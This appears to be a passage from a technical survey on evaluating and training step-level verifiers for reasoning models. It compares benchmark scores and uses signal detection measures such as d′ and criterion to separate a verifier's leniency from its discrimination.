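The newer general models at the top of the table did much better than the older specialised verifier, which had scored 78.3 on ProcessBench. Specialised training still seems useful, since that verifier beat Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general model from the same generation, by 21 points. But the largest gains seem to come from newer models that reason at length. GPT-5, gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B all judged steps better when set to reason for longer. For gpt-oss-120B, step-level F1 rose from 61.5 at the lowest setting to 74.6 at the highest.

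Weak models mostly erred by accepting nearly everything. But step-level figures can exaggerate a verifier's leniency. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B marked only 22.1% of wrong steps as wrong, yet it rejected 78.0% of wrong solutions and accepted only 55.6% of correct ones. One step marked as wrong is enough to reject a solution. If a verifier catches the first error but accepts later steps that follow logically from it, *Hard2Verify* counts each of those steps as a mistake by the verifier.

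*Hard2Verify* treats an F1 of 50 as random guessing and says the specialised verifiers score well below that. This baseline is reasonable for judging steps or whole solutions, but too high for finding the first error. Solutions average about nine steps, so a guesser that passes half of them and picks a random step as the first error in the rest would be right on 50% of the correct solutions and about 5% of the wrong ones, for an F1 of about 10. The specialised verifier's F1 of 37.3 on this task is poor, but well above chance.

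### ProcessBench scores in 2026

The scores below come from a comparison that Fan and colleagues published in September 2026.

| Model | Prompted or trained as a verifier | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of all four parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | prompted | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking with TIPS | trained, generative | 89.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | prompted | 89.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
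| Claude-4.7-Opus | prompted | 85.3 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | trained, scalar | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| GenPRM-32B | trained, generative | 83.1 | 72.8 | 77.6 |
| UniversalPRM-7B | trained | 85.8 | 66.4 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | prompted | 52.1 | 59.4 | 60.3 |

TIPS, the training method that rewards only the verdict on the outcome, raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score above those of two commercial models much newer than o1-mini. The top score is o1-mini's and is the same as in the original 2024 paper. The amount of reasoning a model writes can change its score a great deal, so these results don't show that general models have become worse at checking since then.

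In September 2026, Gan and colleagues reported that the Qwen team's scalar verifier had the best overall result in their comparison. Their own state propagation method scored 4.2 points higher on the MATH part, with much less step-level supervision.

### Cutoffs, prompts and sampling

Choosing the cutoff that gives a scalar verifier its best score on the test data overstates how well the verifier would do on new solutions. For Skywork's two verifiers, ProcessBench chose the cutoff with the highest F1 on GSM8K and used it on all four parts of the benchmark. The GSM8K scores are therefore somewhat inflated, while the other three parts test whether the cutoff also works on harder problems.

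The team also reported scores with the best cutoff for each part, which raised Skywork-PRM-7B's F1 from 53.6 to 54.4 on MATH, from 22.9 to 27.1 on OlympiadBench and from 21.0 to 23.1 on Omni-MATH. Gains of this size could change the ranking of verifiers with similar scores, but they are too small to explain why this verifier did so badly on hard problems.

*Hard2Verify* tried cutoffs from 0.1 to 0.9 on 100 of its own 200 solutions. The published rates for Qwen's verifiers are consistent with a test on 100 solutions, of which only 18 were correct, so one correct solution changes the pass rate by 5.6 points. The prompted models' rates are consistent with a test on all 200. If the scalar verifiers' results come from the same 100 solutions used to tune the cutoffs, those results are too high, and the newer general models are even further ahead than the table shows.

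Fixing the cutoff in advance avoids this problem. For example, Gan and colleagues used 0.5 for their verifier on ProcessBench. But a cutoff of 0.5 penalizes a verifier whose scores are systematically high or low, as PQM's are. It is better to tune the cutoff on separate labelled solutions of similar difficulty, then keep it fixed.

Prompted models don't need a cutoff, but their scores depend on what the prompt asks for. *Hard2Verify* compared a prompt that asks for the position of the first error with one that asks for a verdict on every step, taking the first step marked wrong as the first error. Asking for every verdict raised first-error F1 from 52.5 to 62.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 69.7 to 75.7 for GPT-5, but lowered it from 57.6 to 53.4 for o4-mini and from 45.2 to 33.6 for Seed-OSS-36B. As a result, o4-mini went from 5 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro to 9 points behind.

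Sampling can affect scores even more. *ProcessBench* reports an average F1 of 71.5 for QwQ-32B-Preview with a majority vote over eight checks, but only 49.1 with a single check that always takes the most likely next token. Most of the open models in the original comparison with scalar verifiers had eight votes, so the comparison was not made at equal compute.

### Mistakes in the labels

People found ProcessBench's hardest solutions difficult to label. The first three annotators agreed on 95.9% of the correct GSM8K solutions but only 47.8% of the wrong Omni-MATH solutions. Dropping the unresolved cases improves the labels but probably also makes the test easier than ordinary checking, because it removes the most ambiguous errors.

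The team also discarded solutions that had a wrong final answer but no error the annotators could find, which made up less than 1%. This check can't catch a missed flaw in a solution with the right answer. If such a solution stays in the benchmark as "correct", a verifier that flags the flaw is scored as making a false rejection, and the best verifiers are the most likely to be penalized this way.

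If 5% of the labels in each class were wrong, a perfect verifier would score 95. The actual error rate is unknown, so differences of a point or two near the top of the table mean little. Hard2Verify's extra rounds of review should reduce labeling errors, but its annotators could use language models as aids, so some labels may repeat those models' mistakes.

### Other subjects and software agents

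Most of these tests cover only mathematics. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) lists exceptions, including BIG-Bench Mistake, which covers logic, and MR-Ben, which covers seven fields, among them medicine, physics and code.

Good results in mathematics may not carry over to other subjects. Wang and colleagues tested the same models on grade-school mathematics from ProcessBench and on 450 examples of medical reasoning, asking for a single judgement of each whole solution.

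| Prompted model | Mathematics: errors located | Mathematics: correct solutions passed | Medicine: errors located | Medicine: correct solutions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 65.7% | 93.3% | 27.1% | 84.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 68.6% | 94.3% | 11.6% | 95.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.7% | 79.3% | 44.9% | 33.3% |

All three models located far fewer errors in medicine. Llama still accepted almost every correct solution, whereas DeepSeek rejected two thirds of them. A developer therefore can't assume that a verifier will have the same bias in a new field. But the subject may not be the only cause of the difference, because the errors in the medical examples were planted and the errors in ProcessBench occurred naturally.

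Scores are also low for software agents. Even the best TIPS-trained model that Fan and colleagues tested averaged under 50% on AgentProcessBench, although AgentProcessBench and ProcessBench use different measures. Within AgentProcessBench, training Qwen3-8B with TIPS raised its accuracy from 31.6% to 48.8% on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, but lowered it from 56.8% to 53.6% on HotPotQA, where questions require facts from several documents.

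It is also less clear what should count as an error when an agent uses software tools. *ToolPRMBench* (2026), which has 987 examples of such agents, used language models to mark the first incorrect action. For some tasks, the instructions define an action as incorrect if it uses the wrong tool, skips a required milestone or reaches milestones out of order. A sensible action can therefore count as incorrect because the agent should have done something else first. To detect this, a verifier has to check the action against the task's requirements as well as whether it follows from earlier actions.

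## Telling leniency from poor discrimination

Suppose a verifier checks 100 correct and 100 wrong solutions, and rejects 20 of the correct ones and 90 of the wrong ones. After a developer rewords the prompt, it rejects only 10 of the correct ones. The false rejection rate has halved, but this doesn't by itself show that the verifier has become better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. The rate would also fall if the verifier had become less likely to reject any solution, correct or wrong, and it would be zero if the verifier passed everything.

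The missing number is how many wrong solutions the verifier still rejects. If it is 90, discrimination has improved. If it is 45, the developer could have done as well by reversing half of the rejections at random. If it is 80, the change is about what a looser cutoff would produce, but the share of rejections that are right still rises from 82% to 89%. A measure computed only on rejected solutions would therefore make the extra leniency look like better discrimination.

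### The curve across cutoffs

When a verifier outputs scores, a developer can plot its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve by trying every cutoff and plotting the share of wrong steps rejected against the share of correct steps rejected. Making the verifier stricter or more lenient moves it along this curve, while improving its discrimination moves the curve closer to the corner where the verifier rejects every wrong step and no correct one.

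Verifier B, one of the three hypothetical verifiers introduced at the start, has these points on its curve:

| Rule | Wrong steps rejected | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reject nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Reject scores below 0.1 | 50% | 0% |
| Reject scores below 0.5 | 90% | 10% |
| Reject everything | 100% | 100% |

The area under the straight lines joining these points is 0.925. This is the AUROC, the chance that a random wrong step looks more suspicious than a random correct one, with ties counted as half. Verifier C ranks the steps in the same order, so it also gets 0.925, although its scores are badly calibrated. Verifier A gets only 0.60. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) points out that AUROC doesn't depend on the share of steps that are wrong, while the area under the precision–recall curve does.

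A fixed cutoff can hide a large improvement. In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to score steps in medical reasoning, then tested it on PRMBench's mathematical solutions. They also tested the untrained model with two prompts.

| Qwen3-8B | Wrong steps rejected, cutoff 0.5 | Correct steps passed, cutoff 0.5 | AUROC | Wrong steps rejected when about 98% of correct steps pass |
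|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, same prompt as the trained model | 97.5% | 10.0% | 0.659 | 7.6% |
| Untrained, concise prompt | 92.1% | 17.9% | 0.647 | 8.5% |
| Trained | 24.7% | 97.8% | 0.786 | 24.7% |

When the untrained model's cutoffs were set so that it passed as many correct steps as the trained model, it caught only a third as many errors. At a cutoff of 0.5, training appears to have destroyed the model's ability to find errors, but only because the untrained model was rejecting nearly every step.

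Ordinary F1 can mislead in the same way. In *BioPRM*, by Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026), one verifier rejected 99.9% of flawed laboratory protocols and 99.8% of sound ones. Its AUROC was 0.58, but its F1 was 66.0. GLM-5.3-flash had a lower F1, 56.2, even though it distinguished the protocols better, rejecting 45.1% of the flawed ones and 11.8% of the sound ones.

Two verifiers with the same AUROC can behave very differently at the low false rejection rates that a user needs, so it is better to compare their ROC curves directly where possible, as *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) recommends. Pooling data can also inflate AUROC. If hard problems contain more errors, a verifier that gives low scores to all their steps will appear to discriminate well, even if it can't find the errors within any one problem. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting models that exploit flaws in their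 rewards, reports an average over separate data sources for a similar reason.

### d-prime and the criterion

A generative verifier often returns only a verdict, which gives a single point on the curve. Signal detection theory fills in the rest with an assumption. Each solution produces some amount of suspicion in the verifier, which rejects the solution if the suspicion exceeds a criterion c. Suspicion follows a normal distribution for correct solutions and another for wrong ones, with the same variance, and the means are d′ ("d-prime") standard deviations apart. With zero halfway between the means, the rejection rates are

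P(reject a wrong solution) = Φ(d′/2 − c)

P(reject a correct solution) = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. (*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same equations for a memory test.) In the theory's vocabulary, rejecting a wrong solution is a hit and rejecting a correct one is a false alarm. Solving for the two unknowns gives

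d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −[z(hits) + z(false alarms)] / 2

where z is the inverse of Φ. A higher d′ means better discrimination. A negative c means that the verifier leans towards rejecting, and a positive c that it leans towards passing. For the verifier with 90% hits and 20% false alarms, z is 1.28 and −0.84, so d′ is 2.12 and c is −0.22. The possible outcomes of the new prompt now look quite different:

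| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| New prompt, better discrimination | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0.00 |
| New prompt, more lenient | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| New prompt, half the rejections discarded at random | 45% | 10% | 1.16 | 0.70 |

A single pair of rates can't test the equal-variance assumption. If the assumption holds, plotting z(hits) against z(false alarms) at different cutoffs gives a line with a slope of 1. Cacioli found slopes below 1 in all 42 conditions of a study of language models answering factual questions. Step checking may not have the same slopes, but if its slope were 0.6, loosening the cutoff until false alarms fell from 20% to 10% would lower hits to 84.6% and raise d′ from 2.12 to 2.30, even though both pairs of rates lie on the same line.

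### Does an earlier repair make a verifier lenient?

Automated pipelines often have one model check a solution and then repair it. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, August 2026) tested whether having done this once changes the model's next verdict. The model's context included a finished exchange in which it had checked a different solution and then written a corrected version. The control was an exchange of matching length in which the model only restated a problem in its own words. The request that followed was identical in every condition.

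They tested three open models on 465 correct solutions from ProcessBench, with eight sampled checks per solution, five wordings of the request, and written reasoning turned off. In all 15 combinations of model and wording, false rejections were 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points lower after the check-and-repair exchange than after the control exchange. With the main wording, the control exchange itself raised false rejections by 1.6 points for one model and lowered them by 0.3 points or less for the others, so extra text alone doesn't explain the result.

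Mazaheri and Mazaheri also ran the models on 929 wrong solutions, counting any verdict of "incorrect" as a hit. The d′ and c values below are rough recomputations from the published pooled rates for the main wording. They compare the check-and-repair exchange with no earlier exchange, not with the control.

| Model | Earlier exchange | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | none | 0.908 | 0.185 | 2.22 | −0.22 |
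| | check and repair | 0.905 | 0.157 | 2.32 | −0.15 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | none | 0.901 | 0.232 | 2.02 | −0.28 |
| | check and repair | 0.885 | 0.197 | 2.05 | −0.17 |
| Ministral-3-14B | none | 0.969 | 0.691 | 1.37 | −1.18 |
| | check and repair | 0.957 | 0.626 | 1.40 | −1.02 |

All three models became more lenient, and d′ rose slightly in each. In the full analysis, c shifted towards leniency in all 15 combinations. After correction for multiple comparisons, this shift remained significant in 13 combinations, but the change in d′ was not significant in any.

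That is weaker evidence for unchanged discrimination than it sounds. Under the formulas used, the standard error of a change in d′ is exactly twice that of a change in c, so an effect on d′ has to be twice as large to be detected. The estimates of d′ rose in 13 of the 15 combinations, and the analysis may have missed a small real gain. A smaller test with written reasoning turned on is more convincing. For both Qwen models, d′ changed by less than 0.01 while c rose by 0.09 and 0.06, although this test used only one wording.

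The extra leniency mostly helped here. Balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the pass rate on correct solutions, rose in all 15 combinations, though only six of the gains remained statistically significant after correction. One researcher read 50 of Ministral's false rejections from the condition with no earlier exchange. In 41 cases the model was wrong, in eight a stricter reader could have defended the rejection, and in one the benchmark's label was probably wrong. The audit covered one model and one wording, and had no second reader.

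Whether such a shift helps elsewhere depends on how many of the solutions being checked are wrong. Ministral's false rejection rate fell by 6.5 points and its hit rate by 1.2 points. If half of the solutions are wrong, the shift prevents far more false rejections than it adds missed errors, but if 90% are wrong, it adds more missed errors than it prevents false rejections.

The cause is unclear. One explanation is that the model becomes more likely to repeat its earlier verdict, since most of the Qwen models' earlier checks had ended in "correct". But when Ministral's earlier exchange contained a real error that it had found and fixed, false rejections fell by a further 4.1 to 5.9 points, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. The same comparison was inconclusive for the Qwen models.

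The result describes models that respond to framing, not all models. Before the experiment, Mazaheri and Mazaheri screened out two Gemma models because their false rejection rates barely responded to prompts urging leniency or strictness. For one, Gemma-4-31B, the effect was reversed, and false rejections rose by 1.6 points compared with the control.

Context can also make a verifier stricter. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models judge restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements. When the recommendation came with a detailed account of how carefully the assistant had checked it, false rejections rose from 39% to 60%, and c fell from −0.94 to −1.59. Chen and colleagues conclude that discrimination was unaffected, because d′ did not fall. That conclusion is much less secure than the rise in false rejections, because the models caught almost every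 error in all conditions, and d′ is very unstable when the detection rate is near 100%. Here d′ held steady only because the miss rate fell from 1.4% to zero, a difference of about four judgements out of 285.

### The wording of the prompt

Rewording a prompt can change strictness, discrimination or both. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi et al., 2026) tested six models with three prompts for judging olympiad proofs. With the strictest prompt, which demands a step-by-step evaluation, most models missed almost no errors but rejected many correct proofs. This prompt cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by as much as 27.3%.

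A miss rate near zero can mean that a model found the errors or that it rejected most proofs without finding anything. To tell these apart, Naik and colleagues checked whether GPT-OSS-120B's objections matched errors that another model had annotated. Even with "Extreme Skeptic", the harshest of their new prompts, GPT-OSS-120B correctly identified only 108 of 140 errors. They then combined 12 checks from eight prompts and accepted a proof if at least eight checks passed it. This reduced both missed errors and false rejections, which a change in strictness alone could not do.

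*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) shows that changing the prompt can affect both discrimination and leniency. A prompt that listed the types of error raised detection of omissions by 48 percentage points over a generic prompt, without increasing false rejections. A third prompt, aimed specifically at omissions, raised detection by another 11 points, to about 90%, but also raised false rejections from 20% to 50%. By a rough calculation, d′ fell from 1.65 with the second prompt to 1.28 with the third, so the verifier caught more omissions with the third prompt but was worse at telling them from sound reasoning.

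Prompt wording may matter less for comparing models than for measuring any one of them. In *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests models on spotting fabricated citations, a single change of wording moved false rejection rates by 10 to 37 percentage points. GPT-5.1's rate fell from 58.0% to 21.2% with a terser prompt. The ranking of the four models hardly changed, but four is a small sample, and changing the prompt did reorder some models on Hard2Verify.

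### When a hit requires the exact step

ProcessBench counts an error as located only if the verifier picks the exact step, so the share of errors located is not a plain detection rate and can't be used in the formula for d′. The random guesser from the discussion of Hard2Verify locates about 5% of errors and rejects 50% of correct solutions. The formula would give it a d′ of about −1.6, but its true d′ is 0 because it guesses at random.

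Loosening the cutoff can also help a verifier both locate errors and pass correct solutions, instead of trading one for the other, even when d′ stays the same. Suppose the first error in an eight-step solution is at step 8, and the verifier judges each step independently with a d′ of 2.56. At a strict cutoff, it rejects 90% of wrong steps and 10% of correct ones. It then locates the error 43% of the time, because it often rejects an earlier step, and passes 43% of correct eight-step solutions. At a looser cutoff, it rejects 82% of wrong steps and 5% of correct ones, so it locates the error 57% of the time and passes 66% of correct solutions.

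Zhou and colleagues replaced the basic ProcessBench prompt with one that asks for more critical checking, and Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B each gained about 4 points of F1. Qwen3-1.7B located 2 to 6 points more errors on each part of the benchmark but passed 20 to 29 points fewer correct solutions, so it clearly became stricter. Qwen3-8B located more errors and also passed more correct solutions in three of the four parts. This could reflect better discrimination or only fewer false rejections of early steps, since a verifier that rejects a correct step before the first error gets no credit for locating that error. To tell which, a developer can compute d′ from whether the verifier accepted or rejected each solution, counting every rejection of a wrong solution as a hit, and report separately how often it named the right step.

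## How fine-tuning shifts the tendency to pass or fail solutions

Fine-tuning changes a verifier's strictness for every request, while rewording a prompt changes it for only one. The change is often a side effect of developers' decisions about other things, such as which steps to label or which examples to throw away.

### The share of correct steps in the training data

Let x be everything that a verifier can detect about a step, and w the share of correct steps in its training data. Bayes' rule has a simple form in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p):

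log-odds of "correct" given x = log [P(x | correct) / P(x | wrong)] + log [w / (1 − w)]

The part with x is the evidence from the step itself. The part with w is the same for every step. Cross-entropy trains the score towards this probability, so changing the mix from w₁ to w₂ changes the log-odds of every score by the same amount:

log [w₂ / (1 − w₂)] − log [w₁ / (1 − w₁)]

In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct, so the log-odds of a step being correct are log(0.731/0.269) = 1.0, compared with 0 for an even mix. A verifier trained on this mix therefore has an offset of 1.0 towards "correct". It gives a score of 0.73 to a step whose evidence is perfectly balanced, and at a cutoff of 0.5 it fails a step only if the evidence favours "wrong" by a factor of 2.7 or more.

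The derivation assumes that only the proportions of correct and wrong steps change, while the steps of each kind look the same in both mixes. That assumption holds if a developer drops correct steps at random, but not if the new mix contains a different kind of error.

We can illustrate the size of the effect with the equal-variance model from signal detection theory, using a d′ of 1.5 and a cutoff of 0.5.

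| Correct steps in training | Offset | Wrong steps passed | Correct steps failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −1.1 | 7% | 49% |
| 50% | 0 | 23% | 23% |
| 73.1% | 1.0 | 47% | 8% |
| 90% | 2.2 | 76% | 1% |

The verifier in the third row is perfectly calibrated on its training mix, yet it passes almost half of the wrong steps. Its leniency is sensible on that mix, because it misjudges 18% of all steps, compared with 23% for the verifier trained on an even mix. The leniency does harm if wrong steps are more common in use than in training, or if accepting a wrong step is worse than rejecting a correct one.

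### Errors in the labels

Wrong labels move strictness too, though not by a constant offset. Suppose that a share a of the wrong steps carry the label "correct", and a share b of the correct steps carry the label "wrong". If a step is correct with probability p, its best score is

q = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p)

and a cutoff of 0.5 on q is the same as a cutoff of (0.5 − a) / (1 − a − b) on p. With a = 0.3 and b = 0, the verifier passes any step that has more than a 29% chance of being correct. With the two values swapped, it demands 71%. If a and b are both 0.2, the effective cutoff stays at 50%, and the scores shrink into the range from 0.2 to 0.8.

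If the training labels mark a fraction a of wrong steps as correct, a verifier that fits those labels gives a score of a even to a step that is certainly wrong. When a is above 0.5, no step scores below 0.5, so a verifier with a threshold of 0.5 passes everything. Hard rollout labels can push a above 0.5 for mistakes that the completer often repairs, because the wrong step is labeled correct when the completer still reaches the right answer.

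### PRISM

In June 2026, Agrawal and colleagues tried to make Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the Qwen team's scalar verifier, less lenient by fine-tuning it. Their method, PRISM, uses a pairwise loss on about 26,000 pairs of correct and incorrect steps, built from PRM800K's labels.

To get more wrong steps, PRISM takes a later step from the same solution and treats it as a bad continuation. In the pens and notebooks example, step 1 might be followed by "The change is 50 − 42 = 8 dollars", which is true but comes too early. Adding these later steps raised the total to about 220,000 pairs without any new human labels.

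PRISM then sorts the pairs by how much higher the right step scores than the wrong one. It discards pairs in which the wrong step scores higher, because the team considers them too difficult to learn from reliably. It trains on the rest in four rounds, from the widest score gaps to the narrowest. These rounds used 12,000 pairs from the original set, or 132,000 from the enlarged set.

The table shows the error rates on individual PRMBench steps. The d′ and c values are recalculated from those rates, and a positive c again means the verifier is biased towards passing steps.

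| Training | False acceptance | False rejection | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original verifier) | 69.3% | 4.3% | 1.21 | 1.11 |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% | 1.19 | 0.88 |
| Pairwise loss and curriculum, 12,000 pairs | 60.6% | 7.2% | 1.19 | 0.86 |
| Pointwise loss, 132,000 | 67.0% | 6.0% | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| PRISM, 132,000 pairs | 47.1% | 12.7% | 1.21 | 0.53 |

PRISM cut false acceptances by 22 points and tripled false rejections. The pointwise control, trained with ordinary cross-entropy, had a training set of the same size but no curriculum, so comparing it with PRISM does not isolate the effect of the loss. The curriculum made little difference on the smaller set. The loss does seem to matter, since in another test that used the same right and wrong steps for both losses, the false acceptance rate was 67.3% with the pointwise loss and 61.8% with the pairwise one.

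But d′ is 1.21 both before and after PRISM. Under the equal-variance assumption, a stricter cutoff on the original verifier would have produced the same two error rates without training. Agrawal and colleagues also plotted the error rates across a range of cutoffs and report a better trade-off for PRISM. Both findings can hold if the equal-variance assumption is wrong. For example, if the slope of z(hits) against z(false alarms) were 0.8 instead of 1, the original verifier would catch 48% of wrong steps at PRISM's false rejection rate, compared with PRISM's 53%. About 5 of the 22 points would then come from better discrimination and the rest from greater strictness.

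The paper's theoretical argument for better discrimination is weak. It assumes that pairwise training raises the score of every correct step and lowers the score of every wrong step by the same amount. If correct steps had scored higher, false rejections at a fixed cutoff would have fallen.

PRISM's selection of pairs may explain why it changed strictness so much more than discrimination. A verifier could learn a better ranking from pairs that it ranks in the wrong order, but PRISM discards those. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so in the 57% of the 132,000 remaining pairs where the scores differed by more than 0.5, the wrong step already scored below 0.5. Training on such pairs mostly widens the gap between steps that were already ranked correctly. A correct step at 0.98 has almost no room to rise, so most of the widening has to come from lower scores for wrong steps. The scores of correct steps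 that resemble them probably fall too.

The same selection may explain why false acceptance fell by only 2.3 points in the pointwise control. Pairs contain as many right steps as wrong ones, so the class-balance formula would predict a large shift towards strictness. The formula's assumption fails here because the wrong steps in training were easier than those in the test, and many were out of order rather than mistaken.

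PRISM's gains also depend on what PRMBench counts as an error. On PRMScore, the benchmark's combined measure, the average for redundant and circular steps rose from 52.1 to 59.7 by the last round. The average for contradictions, false facts and similar errors started and ended at 71.0. Some of the false acceptances that PRISM removed were therefore probably redundant but valid steps.

On ProcessBench, PRISM gained little or nothing. After three rounds, the verifier located 72.6% of the errors in the MATH part, up from 67.0%, but passed 82.0% of the correct solutions, down from 91.1%. On OlympiadBench it located 58.5% instead of 54.6% and passed 72.6% instead of 85.5%. Average F1 went from 73.0 to 72.3. (The paper's table labels these columns the other way round, but the original verifier's figures match the Qwen team's results only in this order.)

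Agrawal and colleagues repeated the training with ReasonEval-7B. Between the first and fourth rounds, false acceptance fell from 78.8% to 61.7% and false rejection rose from 4.2% to 13.6%. By the same calculation as above, d′ fell from 0.93 to 0.80, even though PRMScore rose from 61.0 to 62.3. A higher PRMScore can therefore come from a better balance between the two kinds of error, with no gain in discrimination.

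PRISM can still be useful to a developer who wants a stricter verifier, particularly for best-of-N, where Agrawal and colleagues argue that false acceptances do the most damage. But about 84% of PRMBench's steps are correct, so overall accuracy fell from roughly 86% to 82%. A developer who only wants fewer false acceptances, and can tolerate more false rejections, could try moving the cutoff first.

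### Which way published verifiers lean

Agrawal and colleagues write that existing models consistently over-predict correct steps, though their own comparison includes an exception. The table combines that comparison with Song and colleagues' results on the same benchmark and orders the models from most lenient to strictest.

| Model | Correct steps passed | Wrong steps failed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
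| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 95.0% | 13.0% | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 thinking model (prompted) | 89.0% | 49.8% | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| ReasonEval-34B | 79.1% | 48.4% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o (prompted) | 82.9% | 58.2% | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% | 0.7 | −0.3 |
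| Skywork-PRM-7B | 30.1% | 79.7% | 0.3 | −0.7 |

Seven of the nine verifiers lean towards passing, so the tendency is common but not consistent. GenPRM-7B marks almost half of the correct steps as wrong. Skywork-PRM-7B is even stricter, though this may be due to an unsuitable cutoff.

GenPRM's strictness may come partly from its labelling rule, which marks as wrong any step that cuts the estimated success probability by more than a fifth. If a step leaves the true probability unchanged at 0.5 and each estimate comes from 32 rollouts, chance alone will get it labelled wrong about one time in five. Before training, GenPRM's developers removed examples on which a judge model disagreed with the label, which should have eliminated many of these errors.

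The share of training steps labeled "correct" poorly predicts how lenient a generative verifier will be. In ThinkPRM's training set, 92.3% of the step labels were "correct", which would give a scalar verifier an offset of about 2.5. ThinkPRM-7B is far less lenient than that offset implies, probably because its training text was nearly all explanation and its base model could already reason at length.

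### Balancing examples in reinforcement learning

Suppose a verifier earns 1 for each verdict that matches the label, and passes a share u of the correct steps and a share v of the wrong ones. Its average reward is

wu + (1 − w)(1 − v)

and a verifier that passes everything earns w. Take one that checks properly, with u = 80% and v = 40%. If 70.2% of the steps are correct, it earns 0.74, hardly more than the 0.70 for passing everything. With an even mix, it earns 0.70 against 0.50. The reward then equals 1/2 + (u − v)/2, so only the gap between the two pass rates counts. *CoVerRL* (2026) makes a related argument, that balancing right and wrong examples amounts to an implicit form of preference training. *SCI-Verifier* (2025), which checks scientific answers, balances its examples so that the model doesn't rely on the label proportions instead of reasoning.

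Xiong and colleagues ran the cleanest test of label balancing when they built StepWiser. They randomly dropped examples of the more common label until both labels were equally frequent, then compared training on this balanced set with training on all the examples. The table shows averages over the four parts of ProcessBench for 7-billion-parameter verifiers, all trained on labels based on relative progress.

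| Training | Errors located | Correct solutions passed |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, verdict only | 30.6% | 53.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, balanced, verdict only | 39.8% | 61.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, balanced, with explanation | 58.9% | 62.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, unbalanced, with explanation | 35.8% | 72.8% |

Without balancing, the verifier's rate of locating errors was 23 points lower and its rate of passing correct solutions was 10 points higher. Xiong and colleagues describe this as a strong bias towards "correct". That clearly fits GSM8K, where the verifier passed 95.5% of correct solutions instead of 80.0% and located 42.5% of errors instead of 66.5%. But on Omni-MATH, it located 29.4% of errors instead of 49.4% and passed no more correct solutions (49.6%, against 50.2%). The same thing happened with two other ways of turning rollouts into labels. On the hardest problems,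 imbalance seems to have made the verifier worse at finding errors, not just more lenient.

The labels behind this result may also be more imbalanced than the published figure of 56.5% positive. That figure comes from a 1.5-billion-parameter generator with a progress threshold of 0.8. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the team chose a threshold of 0.7, which lets more steps count as positive. At 56.5%, the class-balance formula predicts an offset of only 0.26, which would raise false acceptance from 23% to 28% in the example with a d′ of 1.5.

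Reinforcement learning can still amplify a small bias toward passing or failing steps. StepWiser's verifier learns nothing from a step when its four sampled verdicts agree. If the verifier passes a certain wrong step half the time, all four verdicts agree in 12.5% of cases. If it passes the step 90% of the time, they agree in 66% of cases, so training can correct the error less often as the verifier becomes more lenient on it.

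When the training data contains more wrong solutions than right ones, the bias is instead towards failing solutions. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, trained a verifier of whole solutions on such data, and it drifted towards answering "False" to everything, as RL Tango's verifier had done. They also fixed this with balanced sampling.

Moving from supervised training to reinforcement learning does not in itself make a verifier stricter or more lenient. In the table, the verdict-only verifier located more errors and passed more correct solutions after reinforcement learning. A more lenient cutoff could produce both changes on ProcessBench by removing early false rejections. But allowing an explanation then raised the error-location score by another 19 points with almost no change in the pass rate, which is hard to attribute to strictness alone.

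If most steps in use are correct, training on an even mix of correct and incorrect steps makes the verifier stricter than the real proportions justify. Xiong and colleagues suspect this effect in their own results, where StepWiser was only slightly more accurate than a supervised verifier on held-out steps. The labels were 70.2% positive before balancing.

### gpt-oss-20B before and after tuning

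Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, fine-tuned OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B into a general evaluator called FARE-20B. They used 2.5 million examples of five tasks, including finding errors in steps and choosing the better of two answers. The model wrote four checks for each example. The researchers randomly kept one of the checks that reached the right verdict, and dropped the example if none did. The model then trained on these newly written checks, starting with the examples on which all four were right. This ordering made a large difference to step checking and almost none to comparing answers.

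Average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 73.9 to 84.4, close to GPT-5's 84.6 under the same prompt. F1 alone doesn't show whether the model became stricter, but Zhou and colleagues report both rates on Hard2Verify, the benchmark of recent competition problems.

| Model | Errors located | Correct solutions passed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 19.0% | 90.5% | 31.4 |
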